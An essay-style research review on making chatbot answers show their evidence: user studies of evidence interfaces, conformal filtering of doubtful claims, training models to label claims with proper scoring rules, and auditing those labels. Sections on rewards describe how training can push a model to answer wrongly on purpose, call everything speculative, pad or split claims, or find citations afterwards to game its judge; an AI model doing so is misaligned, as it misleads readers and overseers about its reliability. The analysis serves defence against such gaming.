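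The test should also include the checker's mistakes at their real rate, because labels that are always right would make the scheme look better than it is. It would help if half of the claims with known answers were wrong. On the assumptions used above, the same checker would then raise the share of correct judgements by about five points instead of 0.7. A study with roughly 430 people per group could detect a change of that size, while one with a realistic mix of claims would need many thousands.

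## Showing the evidence, or removing the claim, instead of only labelling it

People in the experiment by Irons and colleagues caught more errors when they saw the relevant paragraphs than when they saw an AI's verdict on the answer. A label could therefore link to the passage behind the claim, so that readers can judge the support for themselves. A system could also delete claims it rates as doubtful, or make them vaguer, before showing the answer.

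### Passages inside the page

Readers seldom follow citations, but they do read evidence that is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each verdict came with a certainty percentage and two boxes that opened to show passages of evidence in the same window. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system called this false with 31% certainty. According to one passage, the original author had meant only badly placed windmills.

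Participants could either use the AI's verdict or call for more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so their discernment was about 38 points. Most of them (64%) opened both passages for every claim they assessed, and only three opened none. By contrast, people in Kim and colleagues' experiment on sources clicked a link in about a quarter of the cases where they had one.

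Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Of these, 55% to 57% opened all the passages, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanation, but they weren't reliably more likely to accept wrong verdicts. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so its finding that explanations did not increase overreliance comes from the same participants.

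Every group had the passages, so the experiment can't show how much they improved people's judgement. It also can't show exactly why people opened them, since the passages were one click away and the participants knew their job was to check facts. In trial sessions, volunteers who had to say whether a claim was true often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would pay attention to the AI.

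The researchers left out the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants tried to guess the source anyway, and some found a passage more credible just because it contained statistics. A label that links to a passage should therefore say who wrote it. Participants who trusted the AI less used the evidence more. If the same is true of chatbot users, those who trust the AI most will be the least likely to open a passage, even though they could benefit most from reading it.

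### Buttons for checking an answer

The experiment by Liao and Sundar suggests that giving people a way to verify an answer does little for those who don't use it. The researchers told 477 participants that they were testing a new health assistant, which then gave each of them incorrect information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose to click one, and the rest had no way to verify the answer.

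According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and seeing the icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of those who had the option clicked, a high rate for an optional check, but they may already have been more doubtful than those who didn't. The required button is a fairer test because people didn't choose whether to click it.

All the answers were wrong, so any loss of trust was an improvement. In real use, a verification tool also has to preserve trust in correct answers, which this experiment couldn't measure.

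### Three interfaces for long answers

A long answer is harder to check than a single verdict, because the reader has to find the doubtful claims first. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for AI answers about scientific papers. The reader can click next to a sentence to split it into claims, then click a claim to see excerpts from the cited papers. Colours show whether an excerpt supports or contradicts the claim, and whether the paper has its own evidence or only cites another paper. Each excerpt links to the highlighted passage in the paper, with a short note on how it relates to the claim. If the excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can sometimes open excerpts from that one too.

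Twenty people, nearly all graduate students, each revised one paragraph with this interface and another with ordinary citations. With the ordinary citations, they also had two commercial tools, a chatbot that answered questions about the cited papers and a table that summarised them. Their task was to correct the text and add detail, as if preparing it for a colleague. An outside expert who didn't know which interface people had used graded the revisions.

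| | Ordinary citations and AI tools | Attribution Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Time before opening a source | 152 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Papers opened | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Typical time on each visit to a paper | 57 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Facts added | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Grade for the revised paragraph, out of 5 | 2.35 | 3.65 |

With the new interface, participants opened more papers, stayed longer and wrote better paragraphs, though the higher grades came mostly from added detail. Five people added false information, all while using the ordinary citations. People made only five corrections, all with the new interface, and a difference based on so few could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that the interface helps people use sources than that it helps them catch errors.

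The excerpts were often poor. The researchers checked 40 pairs of claims and excerpts and judged only 21 of the excerpts relevant. In a stricter check of the 61 excerpts for one sentence, only 10 were precise evidence with the right colour. The system had marked six excerpts as direct contradictions, but none of them contradicted the claim, so a "contested" label based on them would have been wrong.

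Participants did better with the interface despite this high error rate, which would make a bare "sourced" label useless. They could read the excerpts and ignore the bad ones, and seven people pointed out a wrong classification. This is a strong argument for showing the passage, since it lets readers notice the checker's mistakes. The argument may be weaker for the general public, because the questions were about language models and 90% of the participants had taken a course in AI or language processing.

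*PaperTrail* also splits the answer and the papers into claims. Next to the answer, it shows relevant claims from the papers on cards, which are teal if the answer includes the claim and red if it doesn't. A bar shows what share the answer includes. Evidence labels can't reveal omissions, because a missing claim isn't there to label. If a summary of Acme's report left out the auditor's concerns about a large debt, every remaining claim could be correctly labelled "sourced" and the summary would still mislead.

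The 26 participants, scientists and engineers at NASA, edited AI-written drafts about Mars exploration. Their trust in the AI averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler interface. The researchers measured reliance by comparing each edited draft with the original, where a score of 1 meant no changes. The scores were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface, which is not a reliable difference. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and one described it as cluttered on a small laptop screen.

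U-Lens helps readers choose what to check, but it doesn't show them a source passage. It highlights doubtful parts of an answer and ranks them in a list. Each item opens a card that explains what may be wrong and suggests a next step, such as searching the web or asking another model. Mei and colleagues compared it with a simpler display that used the same underlying scores to rate the support for each sentence as low, medium or high.

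The 18 participants had to prepare an AI answer for a teammate and could check only five items. They finished in 22 minutes with U-Lens and 29 minutes with the simple ratings. With U-Lens, they used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on items that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the ratings. They also wrote better notes to the teammate with U-Lens and found the work less demanding.

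People judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the ratings, but the difference could be due to chance. Almost everything they checked with U-Lens was wrong, so they must have missed about a quarter of the errors even after looking into them. After finding a suspicious claim, people still have to judge whether it is wrong, and a passage on the card might have helped them do that.

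The test conditions also favoured U-Lens. The answers came from a small model, and the researchers avoided answers with almost no errors. If errors were rare, a ranked list would lead people to check many more sound claims. Some participants also worried about what the highlights missed, which is a risk with any partial labelling. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

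### Why some designs changed only attitudes

The design of the PaperTrail test may explain why evidence made participants warier but didn't change what they did. PaperTrail attached its evidence to the chatbot's replies, while participants were editing a separate draft. Someone who found an unsupported claim in a reply still had to work out whether the draft had a similar problem. In the Attribution Gradients study, the evidence was attached to the paragraph that participants were revising.

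PaperTrail also took about 90 seconds to answer a new question and annotate the answer, and participants had about 20 minutes per task. More than half said the time limit was a problem, and one said it made them depend on the AI more. Kambhamettu and colleagues prepared all their excerpts before the sessions began, so their participants never had to wait. A commercial chatbot would have to find its excerpts while the user waits, or show the answer first and add them afterwards.

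The comparison also made an effect harder to detect, because PaperTrail's simpler interface already let people click on a highlighted sentence and read the source text. The test therefore measured what claim-by-claim matching adds to that, and it can't show whether source text is better than no source text.

The way researchers measure behaviour can also hide a change. PaperTrail's reliance score counts edited words regardless of quality, so a participant who verified a correct draft and left it unchanged would appear completely reliant on the AI, while one who replaced good sentences with bad ones would appear independent. The expert grades in the Attribution Gradients study are a better measure, though the experts gave credit for added detail as well as accuracy.

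All three studies are small. By a standard calculation, a study in which 18 people each try two designs has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The ten-point gain in accuracy with U-Lens may therefore be real. PaperTrail's results come from 26 of its 38 participants, because the researchers excluded those who rushed, typed nonsense or found the system too slow to use properly.

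The tasks in all these studies gave people a reason to check. U-Lens participants couldn't finish until they had used all five checks, and participants in the other two studies had instructions to improve a text. Someone asking a chatbot about dinner or a headache has no such instructions. The studies show that good access to evidence helps people who have already decided to check, but they don't show how many people would make that decision on their own.

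### Removing doubtful claims or making them vaguer

Deleting a doubtful claim protects even readers who never check anything. Do and Geyer compared deletion with highlighting in their experiment on AI-written biographies. In one example, the original sentence was "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", and the move to Paris was in doubt. One group would see "He studied architecture [..]". Another would read a vaguer version, that he studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s.

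To make claims vaguer, the researchers used an existing dataset of biographies split into single facts, each of which people had judged for accuracy. A language model then rewrote the wrong facts in vaguer terms and joined all the facts back into sentences. The researchers corrected the results by hand.

| Treatment of the biographies | Trust in the AI, out of 5 | Perceived correctness, out of 5 | Statements judged correctly |
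|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78% |
| Wrong claims highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66% |
| Right claims highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78% |
| Wrong claims removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86% |
| Wrong claims made vaguer | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90% |

Removing wrong claims or making them vaguer reliably raised trust and perceived correctness compared with the other three treatments. Both edits also led to more correct judgements than highlighting the wrong claims, but their advantage over plain text could be due to chance. People didn't rate the edited biographies as reliably less complete or coherent, even though some had visible gaps, and they weren't reliably keener to use the system.

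The statement that participants had to judge was sometimes one of the wrong claims. Those who read an edited biography had never seen the AI make that claim, so they had less reason to believe it. This is how removal should work, but it means that their judgement scores don't show whether they had become better at judging what they read.

The editing was also close to perfect, because people had decided which claims were wrong. An automatic checker would make mistakes. If a system deleted everything that the checker in the earlier example flags, it would lose almost as many right claims as wrong ones. If it mistakenly put a caution label on a right claim instead, readers could still see the claim and check it.

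Making a claim vaguer loses less information than deleting it, but the vaguer claim can still be wrong. "In the 1950s" is false if the architect moved abroad in 1949. Some claims are also useful only when they are precise. A vague drug dose, such as "a small amount", could be more dangerous than stating no dose.

### A stated chance that the remaining claims are right

A system that removes claims needs a rule for deciding which ones are too doubtful to keep. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Mohri and Hashimoto propose a rule that guarantees a maximum chance of error. The user picks the maximum, such as 10%, and the system removes enough doubtful claims to stay within it. The method applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases with known outcomes to set limits for new ones.

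First, the system splits an answer into claims and gives each one a confidence score. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, an answer about Abraham Lincoln makes three claims, about his birthplace, his office and what he was best known for. It wrongly says he was born in Idaho. Suppose the birthplace claim scores 0.35 and the two correct claims score 0.98 and 0.90 (invented scores). A threshold just above 0.35 would remove the error and keep the rest, so it is the lowest safe threshold for this answer.

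Next, the developers find the lowest safe threshold for each of many other answers whose claims people have already checked. With 99 checked answers, they sort the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and choose the 90th for a 10% chance of error. The system then removes every claim in a new answer that scores below this threshold and joins the remaining claims into a shorter answer.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new question is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its own lowest safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the sorted list. In 90 of these places, it is no higher than the chosen threshold. The chance that every remaining claim is right is therefore at least 90%. In general, with *n* checked answers and an acceptable error rate *α*, the developers choose the threshold in place

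⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

This is a demanding standard, because a single wrong claim makes the whole answer count as a failure. If 20 claims remain and their errors are independent, each claim needs about a 99.5% chance of being right for all 20 to be right 90% of the time. With the earlier checker, 94% of the remaining claims are right, so an answer with 20 of them would have no errors only about 29% of the time. A system may have to delete many more claims to reach 90%.

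How much it deletes depends on how well the scores separate wrong claims from correct ones. If wrong claims usually score low, the threshold can be low and most of the answer remains. If the scores barely distinguish the two, the threshold has to be so high that little remains. The guarantee still holds in that case, since an empty answer contains no errors. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) reports that Mohri and Hashimoto kept a significant proportion of the original text.

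The 90% is also an average over questions. A system could be right on 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones and still meet it. The guarantee doesn't apply to a different kind of question, so a threshold based on biographies wouldn't guarantee anything about answers on drug doses. An answer counts as "right" if it agrees with the body of knowledge the checkers used, so it can repeat an error in that knowledge and still count as right.

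The method needs claims that people can mark as right or wrong, so it doesn't suit Acme's forecast or the accounting dispute. It also evaluates each claim separately, so it could keep an inferred claim, such as the 10% growth, and delete last year's revenue, which the reader would need in order to check the calculation.

However, the argument about ranks doesn't require the system to delete low-scoring claims. The system could keep them and mark them as doubtful, and the same guarantee would apply to the unmarked claims. A missing label would then have a precise meaning: in at least 90% of such answers, every unmarked claim is right. Readers would still have to understand that the figure describes answers in general, not the one on their screen.

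### Whether it is fair to hide doubt

The main objection to removing claims is that it raises trust without showing readers the system's limits. If a model gets 15 of the 34 facts in a biography wrong and a filter removes those 15, the reader sees an accurate biography and can't tell how unreliable the model is. They may then trust the same model somewhere the filter doesn't work. Do and Geyer asked participants how much they agreed that they understood when the AI's answers might be wrong. Agreement averaged 3.69 out of 5 with the wrong claims highlighted, 3.12 with them removed and 2.97 with them made vaguer. These differences could be due to chance, but they fit the objection.

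Removing a claim also takes a decision away from the reader. A patient might want to hear about a possible side effect even if the evidence for it is weak. The commercial pressure to drop caution labels is also a pressure to remove claims, since removing them seems to raise trust.

Do and Geyer reply that removing errors makes the answer more accurate, so readers are right to trust it more. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers don't say what they believe to be false. They also cite earlier research in which users were puzzled that an AI would highlight its own mistakes instead of leaving them out. An expert who suspects that a date is wrong would normally look it up or leave it out, and few people would call that concealment.

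I find the reply convincing for claims that a source clearly contradicts, since there is little reason to show a reader a false date with a warning on it. The reply is much weaker when the system merely lacks evidence, because the claim may well be true, and the experiment doesn't cover that case. Higher trust is justified only if the filter catches most errors, and readers can't tell whether it does.

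Removing speculative or contested claims often defeats the purpose of the answer. Someone who asks whether Acme's revenue will grow wants a forecast, and deleting it because nobody can prove it leaves the question unanswered. If a system deleted only the analysts' criticism of Acme's accounting because their case scored slightly lower than the auditor's, it would make the auditor's disputed view look like fact. Training a model to abstain from doubtful claims carries the same risk.

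A system that removes a claim should show that it has done so. Do and Geyer interviewed six people about the design, and most preferred the short "[..]" to a silent deletion or a longer notice, partly because the remaining text might not fit together. Readers could also open that mark, like the passages in the fact-checking experiment, to see the deleted claim and why it was removed. Most readers would then get the more accurate text, and anyone who wanted the weak evidence about a side effect could still find it.

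## Training a model to label its own claims

Most of the labels discussed so far come from a checker that works on a finished answer. A developer could instead train the model to label each claim as it writes. The usual method would be reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The developer needs claims to score, a judge that decides whether each label is right, and a reward that is highest on average when the model labels honestly, because training will tend to reinforce any other habit that scores higher.

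### A reward for honest probabilities

Probabilities are the simplest case. Suppose the model states a probability *q* that a claim is true, and *o* is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if not. The Brier reward is

1 − (*q* − *o*)².

If the claim's true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *q*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the model's stated probability, *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. If the true chance is 0.6, a stated probability of 0.6 scores 0.76 on average, while 0.95 scores 0.64. The overconfident model scores higher when the claim is true (nearly 1, compared with 0.84) but much lower when the claim is false (0.10, compared with 0.64).

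A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and many natural-looking rewards lack it. Suppose the reward were 1 minus the distance between *q* and *o*, without the square. For a claim with a 60% chance of being true, reporting 0.6 would earn 0.52 on average, and reporting 1 would earn 0.60. Training would push the model to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

### Keeping the answers right

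The Brier reward can encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose when the model also chooses the answer. A model that states its true chance of being right, *p*, earns 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest when *p* is 0 or 1. A model with a 60% chance of solving a problem earns 0.76 on average by trying, but it can earn 1 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a probability of 0.

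Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that adding a point for a correct answer fixes this. An honest attempt then scores 1 + *p*² on average, which rises with the chance of being right, so the 60% attempt scores 1.36 and the deliberate error still scores 1. But if the Brier part counts double, a deliberate error scores higher on average than an honest attempt whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%.

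Tan, Lin and colleagues tested these predictions on small models in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). The table shows one model's accuracy after training on questions that require combining several texts. The researchers had removed some of these texts.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
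| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a badly balanced reward, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double Brier reward caused the largest relative drop in accuracy on hard questions, as the theory predicts. It hardly lowered accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to almost zero on another, so a good result on one test doesn't show that a flawed reward is safe.

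Calibration training with the balanced reward works well on familiar kinds of question. Damani and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On questions like those in the training data, the gap was 0.37 after ordinary training for correctness and 0.03 with the Brier term added, while accuracy barely changed (63.0% and 62.1%). On maths, the gap was 0.26 after ordinary training and 0.10 with the Brier term. On six other sets of questions, the model trained on the text questions still had a gap of 0.21. That is less than half the 0.46 after ordinary training, but it is as large as the gap for a chatbot that states 80% confidence and is right 59% of the time.

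Asking the model to write out its doubts before giving a number helped much less than the reward did. The model trained only for correctness still had a gap of 0.34 when it wrote out its doubts first.

### Probabilities in long answers

These experiments attach one number to one short answer, but a chatbot's answer contains many claims. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train on whole paragraphs in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They had a model write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merged these into one paragraph that expressed confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared, and the first model learned to imitate the result.

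The next step was reinforcement learning, in which a simulated reader used the model's paragraph to estimate the answer to a related question, and the reward depended on the probability that reader assigned to the correct answer. This design is attractive because it rewards what a reader can conclude from the text, not just the number stated in it. Human readers also made better-calibrated estimates with this model than with one trained only to be factual, and their accuracy was similar or better. But they were told to ignore what they already knew, which real users won't do.

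In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. They used a logarithmic reward, which is also a proper scoring rule but penalizes confident errors more severely. On one set of fixed texts, the average squared error of the scores was 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 14.5 for the best earlier method, which generates several answers and compares them. The trained model was about 20 times faster than that method.

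Training mainly made the percentages more accurate. The scores' ranking of sentences had a correlation of 0.57 with the sentences' actual accuracy under both methods. A reader deciding which sentences to check needs a good ranking more than exact percentages, so for that purpose the trained scores would have been about as useful as the older ones, with less computation.

The newest of these methods gives each claim its own probability. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) first tried one reward for both correct claims and accurate confidence. This reward favoured honesty in theory but failed to teach it, and the model ended up giving about 95% of its claims a confidence above 0.9. As training made more claims correct, high confidence was usually right. The reward also applied to whole answers, which differed mainly in their claims, so it gave little information about whether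 each confidence was suitable.

Liu and Wang then trained for the two goals separately. They first showed the model pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences and trained it to prefer the better-calibrated one. They then rewarded correct claims, without letting this training act directly on the words and numbers that expressed confidence. On a general test of factual writing, the resulting model gave a correct claim higher confidence than a wrong one about 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the best version of the joint reward and 50% for guessing. The share of correct claims rose from 78% before these two steps to 84% after them.

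### Why a probability can't replace a label

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities show how confident the model is in a claim, not what evidence it has for it. If Acme's $847.2 million and its 10% growth are each 97% likely to be correct, the Brier reward trains the model to say 97% for both, regardless of whether it copied or calculated each figure.

*Knowledization* (2026), a proposal for controlling what a system asserts, similarly separates a model's confidence from whether a source is available, and both from whether that source supports the particular claim. *PAGR* (2026) builds the distinction into a retrieval system that sorts statements into "base", "derived" and "hypothesis". Only evidence or a valid derivation, not a language model's score or assertion, can move a statement out of the "hypothesis" class.

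The Brier reward also depends on whether the claim is true, so it can't be calculated for Acme's forecast until the outcome is known, and it can't be calculated at all for the accounting dispute. A judge can assess the label "speculative" today, because the label describes only the evidence available now.

### A test for each label

Each label therefore needs its own test, and the model has to supply something the judge can inspect.

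| Label | What the model supplies | What the judge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sourced | A passage | Whether the passage states the claim |
| Inferred | The premises and the step | Whether the premises have support and the conclusion follows |
| Speculative | A record of its search | Whether a proper search also finds no adequate support |
| Contested | A passage from each side | Whether competent, independent sources really conflict |

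The "sourced" test should apply to individual claims, not whole sentences. *CiteEval* (2025) gives the example of a sentence comparing two network devices, a hub and a switch. The cited page supports the part about hubs, but the part about switches comes from the model's memory. A citation at the end of the sentence could lead readers to trust both parts.

To check the 10% growth claim, the judge would look up both revenue figures, and a calculator could check the division. Whether Acme is "doing well" is much harder to test, because the judge has to decide whether the premises are enough to support that conclusion. For the accounting claim, the judge has to check that the sources are independent, since ten articles repeating one analyst's note are still one source.

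Some claims pass more than one test, so the judge also needs an order of priority. A reasonable rule is to give "contested" priority over "sourced", and to accept "speculative" only if the claim fails the other three tests.

The rewards should reflect how harmful each mistake is. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz scoring rule from earlier work that can be adapted for this. A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), so answering scores better on average than not answering only if the chance of being right is above *t*. A false "sourced" label is the most dangerous error, so a developer might set *t* at 80% for that label, which would take away 4 points for a mistake. For "speculative", *t* could be 50%, and a mistake would lose 1 point. A "not checked" label would earn 0.

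Suppose the model has found a passage that may or may not support a claim. If the passage doesn't support the claim, the claim is speculative. The table shows the average reward for each label if the judge makes no mistakes.

| Chance that the passage supports the claim | "Sourced" | "Speculative" | "Not checked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |

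The best choice is "speculative" below 50%, "not checked" between 50% and 80%, and "sourced" above 80%. These penalties are only illustrative, but they show that training can reward honest labeling without requiring the model to state a probability.

The model will also learn the judge's definitions, including the bad ones. If the judge's instructions count anything that follows directly from a source as supported, as those in *LLMpedia* do, the model will learn to call the 10% "sourced".

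### What citation training has achieved

Among existing work, the system by Wei and colleagues comes closest to rewarding a model for specific labels. It marks each link between a sentence and its source as quotation, compression or inference. They first trained a model on answers with expert-checked links, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the reference answer's wording and reproducing its links. A link earned credit only if the document, the sentence and the type of link were all correct.

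The finished model scored 51 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of its links that were correct with the share of the correct links it found. The best of the 14 other models tested scored 45. Most of the skill came from imitating the examples, since the model already scored 50 before reinforcement learning. All the models did worse at labeling inference than quotation, which suggests that the "inferred" label may be less reliable, even though it marks the claims readers most need help with.

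Both parts of the reward were necessary. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only the links, the link score rose to 60 but the answers became much less like the reference answers. When they rewarded only the wording, the link score fell to 25. One limitation that would matter for a chatbot is that the reward compares links with a fixed reference, so a model gets no credit for citing a different but equally good sentence.

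*ATTRICITE* (2026) has a similar limitation. It trains a small model to search for papers and choose the one that a published author cited at a given point in a text. The model gets a reward only for picking that paper, so it learns to find likely sources, but the reward doesn't test whether the chosen paper supports the claim. Neither system covers speculative or contested claims.

Software can label the source of a claim without training the model to do so. In *Truth for Believable AI* (2026), software records whether each claim came from the model's memory, a retrieved document, a derivation rule or something the user said, and tags it accordingly. Because the model doesn't choose the tag, it can't learn to pick whichever tag is rewarded. But a tagged claim can still be poorly supported, because a model can retrieve the right page and misread it. The boundary between memory and inference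 is also ambiguous, as the paper acknowledges.

### Gaming the reward

Rewarding a model for its labels gives it new ways to score well without being useful. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever behavior gets the most reward.

#### Calling everything speculative

If the judge accepts the model's own report that a search found nothing, the label "speculative" will always pass and earn 1 point, while "sourced" could lose 4. The model would then learn to search badly or not at all.

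The judge can counter this by running its own searches, but it may need many of them. If the model writes 16 answers to each training question and each answer has 20 claims, the judge may have to run 320 searches per question. The judge will also miss some sources. If it finds existing support only 70% of the time, then under the penalties above, the model scores better on average by labeling a claim "speculative" whenever the chance that support exists is below about 71%, instead of 50%.

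An easier option is to include many questions whose answers appear in documents the developer already knows. The judge can then recognise a false "speculative" label without searching. However, the model trains on unusually clear-cut cases and may still overuse the label on open questions.

#### Padding with easy claims

A model can also raise its score by adding claims that are easy to label. If it labels three of five difficult claims correctly, then adds 15 obvious facts and labels them all correctly, its share of correct labels rises from 60% to 90%. *Core* (2024) describes two such tricks for raising factual accuracy scores: making vague or trivially true statements, and repeating the facts most likely to be right. Something similar may happen unintentionally. Band and colleagues attributed part of their models' high accuracy on biographies to a larger share of less precise claims.

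Liu and Wang give the model 1 point for each right claim and subtract 0.6 points for every claim, right or wrong. A right claim therefore adds 0.4 and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. This discourages guesses, but the model can still earn points by stating obvious facts, so they also reject answers that don't address the question closely enough. If the penalty is too high, the model leaves out useful claims. When Liu and Wang set it to 1 point, even a right claim added nothing, and the model became too cautious and covered fewer of the relevant facts.

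If a model is trained to label its evidence, a penalty based on whether a claim is true would also discourage forecasts, even honestly labelled ones. The penalty should depend on whether the claim helps answer the question, though that is harder to judge.

Another countermeasure is to reward coverage of a list of facts the answer should contain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses a score that combines accuracy with coverage of a supplied list, so padding an answer with claims from outside the list doesn't raise its score. This works for summarising a given set of facts, but for most questions nobody can list every claim that a good answer might include.

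#### Splitting claims

If every correctly labelled claim earns a point, the model can earn more by splitting one claim into several. "Acme's revenue in the second quarter was $847.2 million" could become three claims: that Acme had revenue, that it reported revenue for the second quarter, and that the amount was $847.2 million. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each claim doesn't remove the incentive. If a correctly labelled claim still earns 0.4 points after the penalty, splitting it into three raises the total from 0.4 to 1.2.

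A developer can't just tell the model to split claims as far as possible, because splitting has no natural endpoint. Metropolitansky and Larson also cite earlier research which found that smaller claims don't consistently improve fact-checking. It is better to have a separate program split the claims, so that the model can't choose the units on which it is scored. But the program's mistakes then become part of the training signal, and the model may learn to write sentences that the program splits in the model's favour.

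*Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and not repetitive. This removes most of what a model gains by splitting claims, but it can also remove credit for claims the reader needs. For example, last year's revenue of $770.2 million can be calculated from this year's figure and the 10% growth, so a strict filter might treat it as repetition. But it is one of the two premises a reader needs to check the growth figure. The filter should exempt the premises of inferred claims, though this would again give the model a small opportunity to pad its answers.

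#### Finding the citation afterwards

A model can write a claim from memory and then look for a page that seems to support it. The resulting "sourced" label may still be correct, but the model can also keep trying pages until the judge accepts one. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of unsuitable passages and its mistakes are independent, a model that tries ten unsuitable passages has a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted.

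Rewarding correct answers doesn't discourage after-the-fact citation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search systems trained for correct answers with the models they were built from, on four datasets. The rate of after-the-fact citation didn't change reliably in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and it rose by three percentage points in the other. No part of the reward measured whether a sentence came from the passage cited for it.

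One countermeasure is to collect quotations before writing the answer. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a model extracts claims from documents together with the exact words that support each one, and software drops any claim whose quotation it can't find in the document. The final text is built from the remaining claims. This prevents invented quotations and gives the model less opportunity to write a claim first and look for a citation afterward. However, the software also drops some sound claims because the model miscopied their quotations. A real quotation can also fail to support its claim, so the judge still has to compare the two.

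A developer could also adapt a test from *Cited but Unused* (2026) by changing a fact in the passage and rewarding the model only if its answer changes too. This would require a second answer for each example, and it might teach the model to repeat a document's claims even when they are wrong.

The judge is still a weak point. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found signs that superficial features of a text can influence automatic scores, and tested whether adding a sentence that merely says the text agrees with the source would raise them. The developer can use a second judge, built on a different model, for a random share of the labels and withhold the reward when the two disagree. This makes training slower and more expensive, and honest labels also go unrewarded in difficult cases where good judges disagree.

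## Checking whether the labels are accurate

A model can learn to get high scores from the judge used in training without labelling its claims correctly, so a high score doesn't show that readers can rely on the labels. To find out whether they can, someone has to compare a sample of the finished labels with the judgements of people who haven't seen those labels.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor is testing a chatbot that uses the four labels. The auditor collects answers on health, money, science and other subjects, and has people split them into claims, because the chatbot's splitter may skip forecasts and opinions. The auditor then draws 400 claims at random, taking at most two from each answer because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

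An audit limited to one topic can greatly underestimate the error rate in others. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 17.4% of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited in answers about healthcare didn't open, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

Two people independently label each claim. They see the answer and every page the chatbot retrieved, but not the labels or the citation marks, because a citation mark would suggest that the system had labeled the claim "sourced". They can also search for other sources, so that they can find disputes the chatbot missed. After recording their labels, they open the passage cited for each "sourced" claim and check whether it states the claim.

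There is good reason to hide the system's labels from the people checking them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judgements with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o on whether cited passages gave full, partial or no support to the sentences citing them, using about 11,000 sentence-passage pairs. People chose the same answer as GPT-4o 56% of the time when they hadn't seen its judgement, and 72% when they had. The two conditions covered different topics, which may explain part of the gap, but seeing GPT-4o's answer probably also swayed people towards it.

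The auditor next measures how well the two people agree. Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two people, is

(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *a* is the share of claims on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two people classified the evidence in chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them. They agreed on 70% of the replies, for a kappa of 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37%. If labels for claims are equally hard to agree on, a system that copied one person's labels exactly would score only 70% against the other's. The auditor should therefore have a third person settle disagreements, and also report results for just the claims on which the first two agreed.

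The table sets the system's labels against the people's final ones, using invented numbers.

| System's label | People: sourced | People: inferred | People: speculative | People: contested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced | 170 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 200 |
| Inferred | 40 | 48 | 6 | 2 | 96 |
| Speculative | 38 | 9 | 33 | 5 | 85 |
| Contested | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 19 |
| Total | 250 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 400 |

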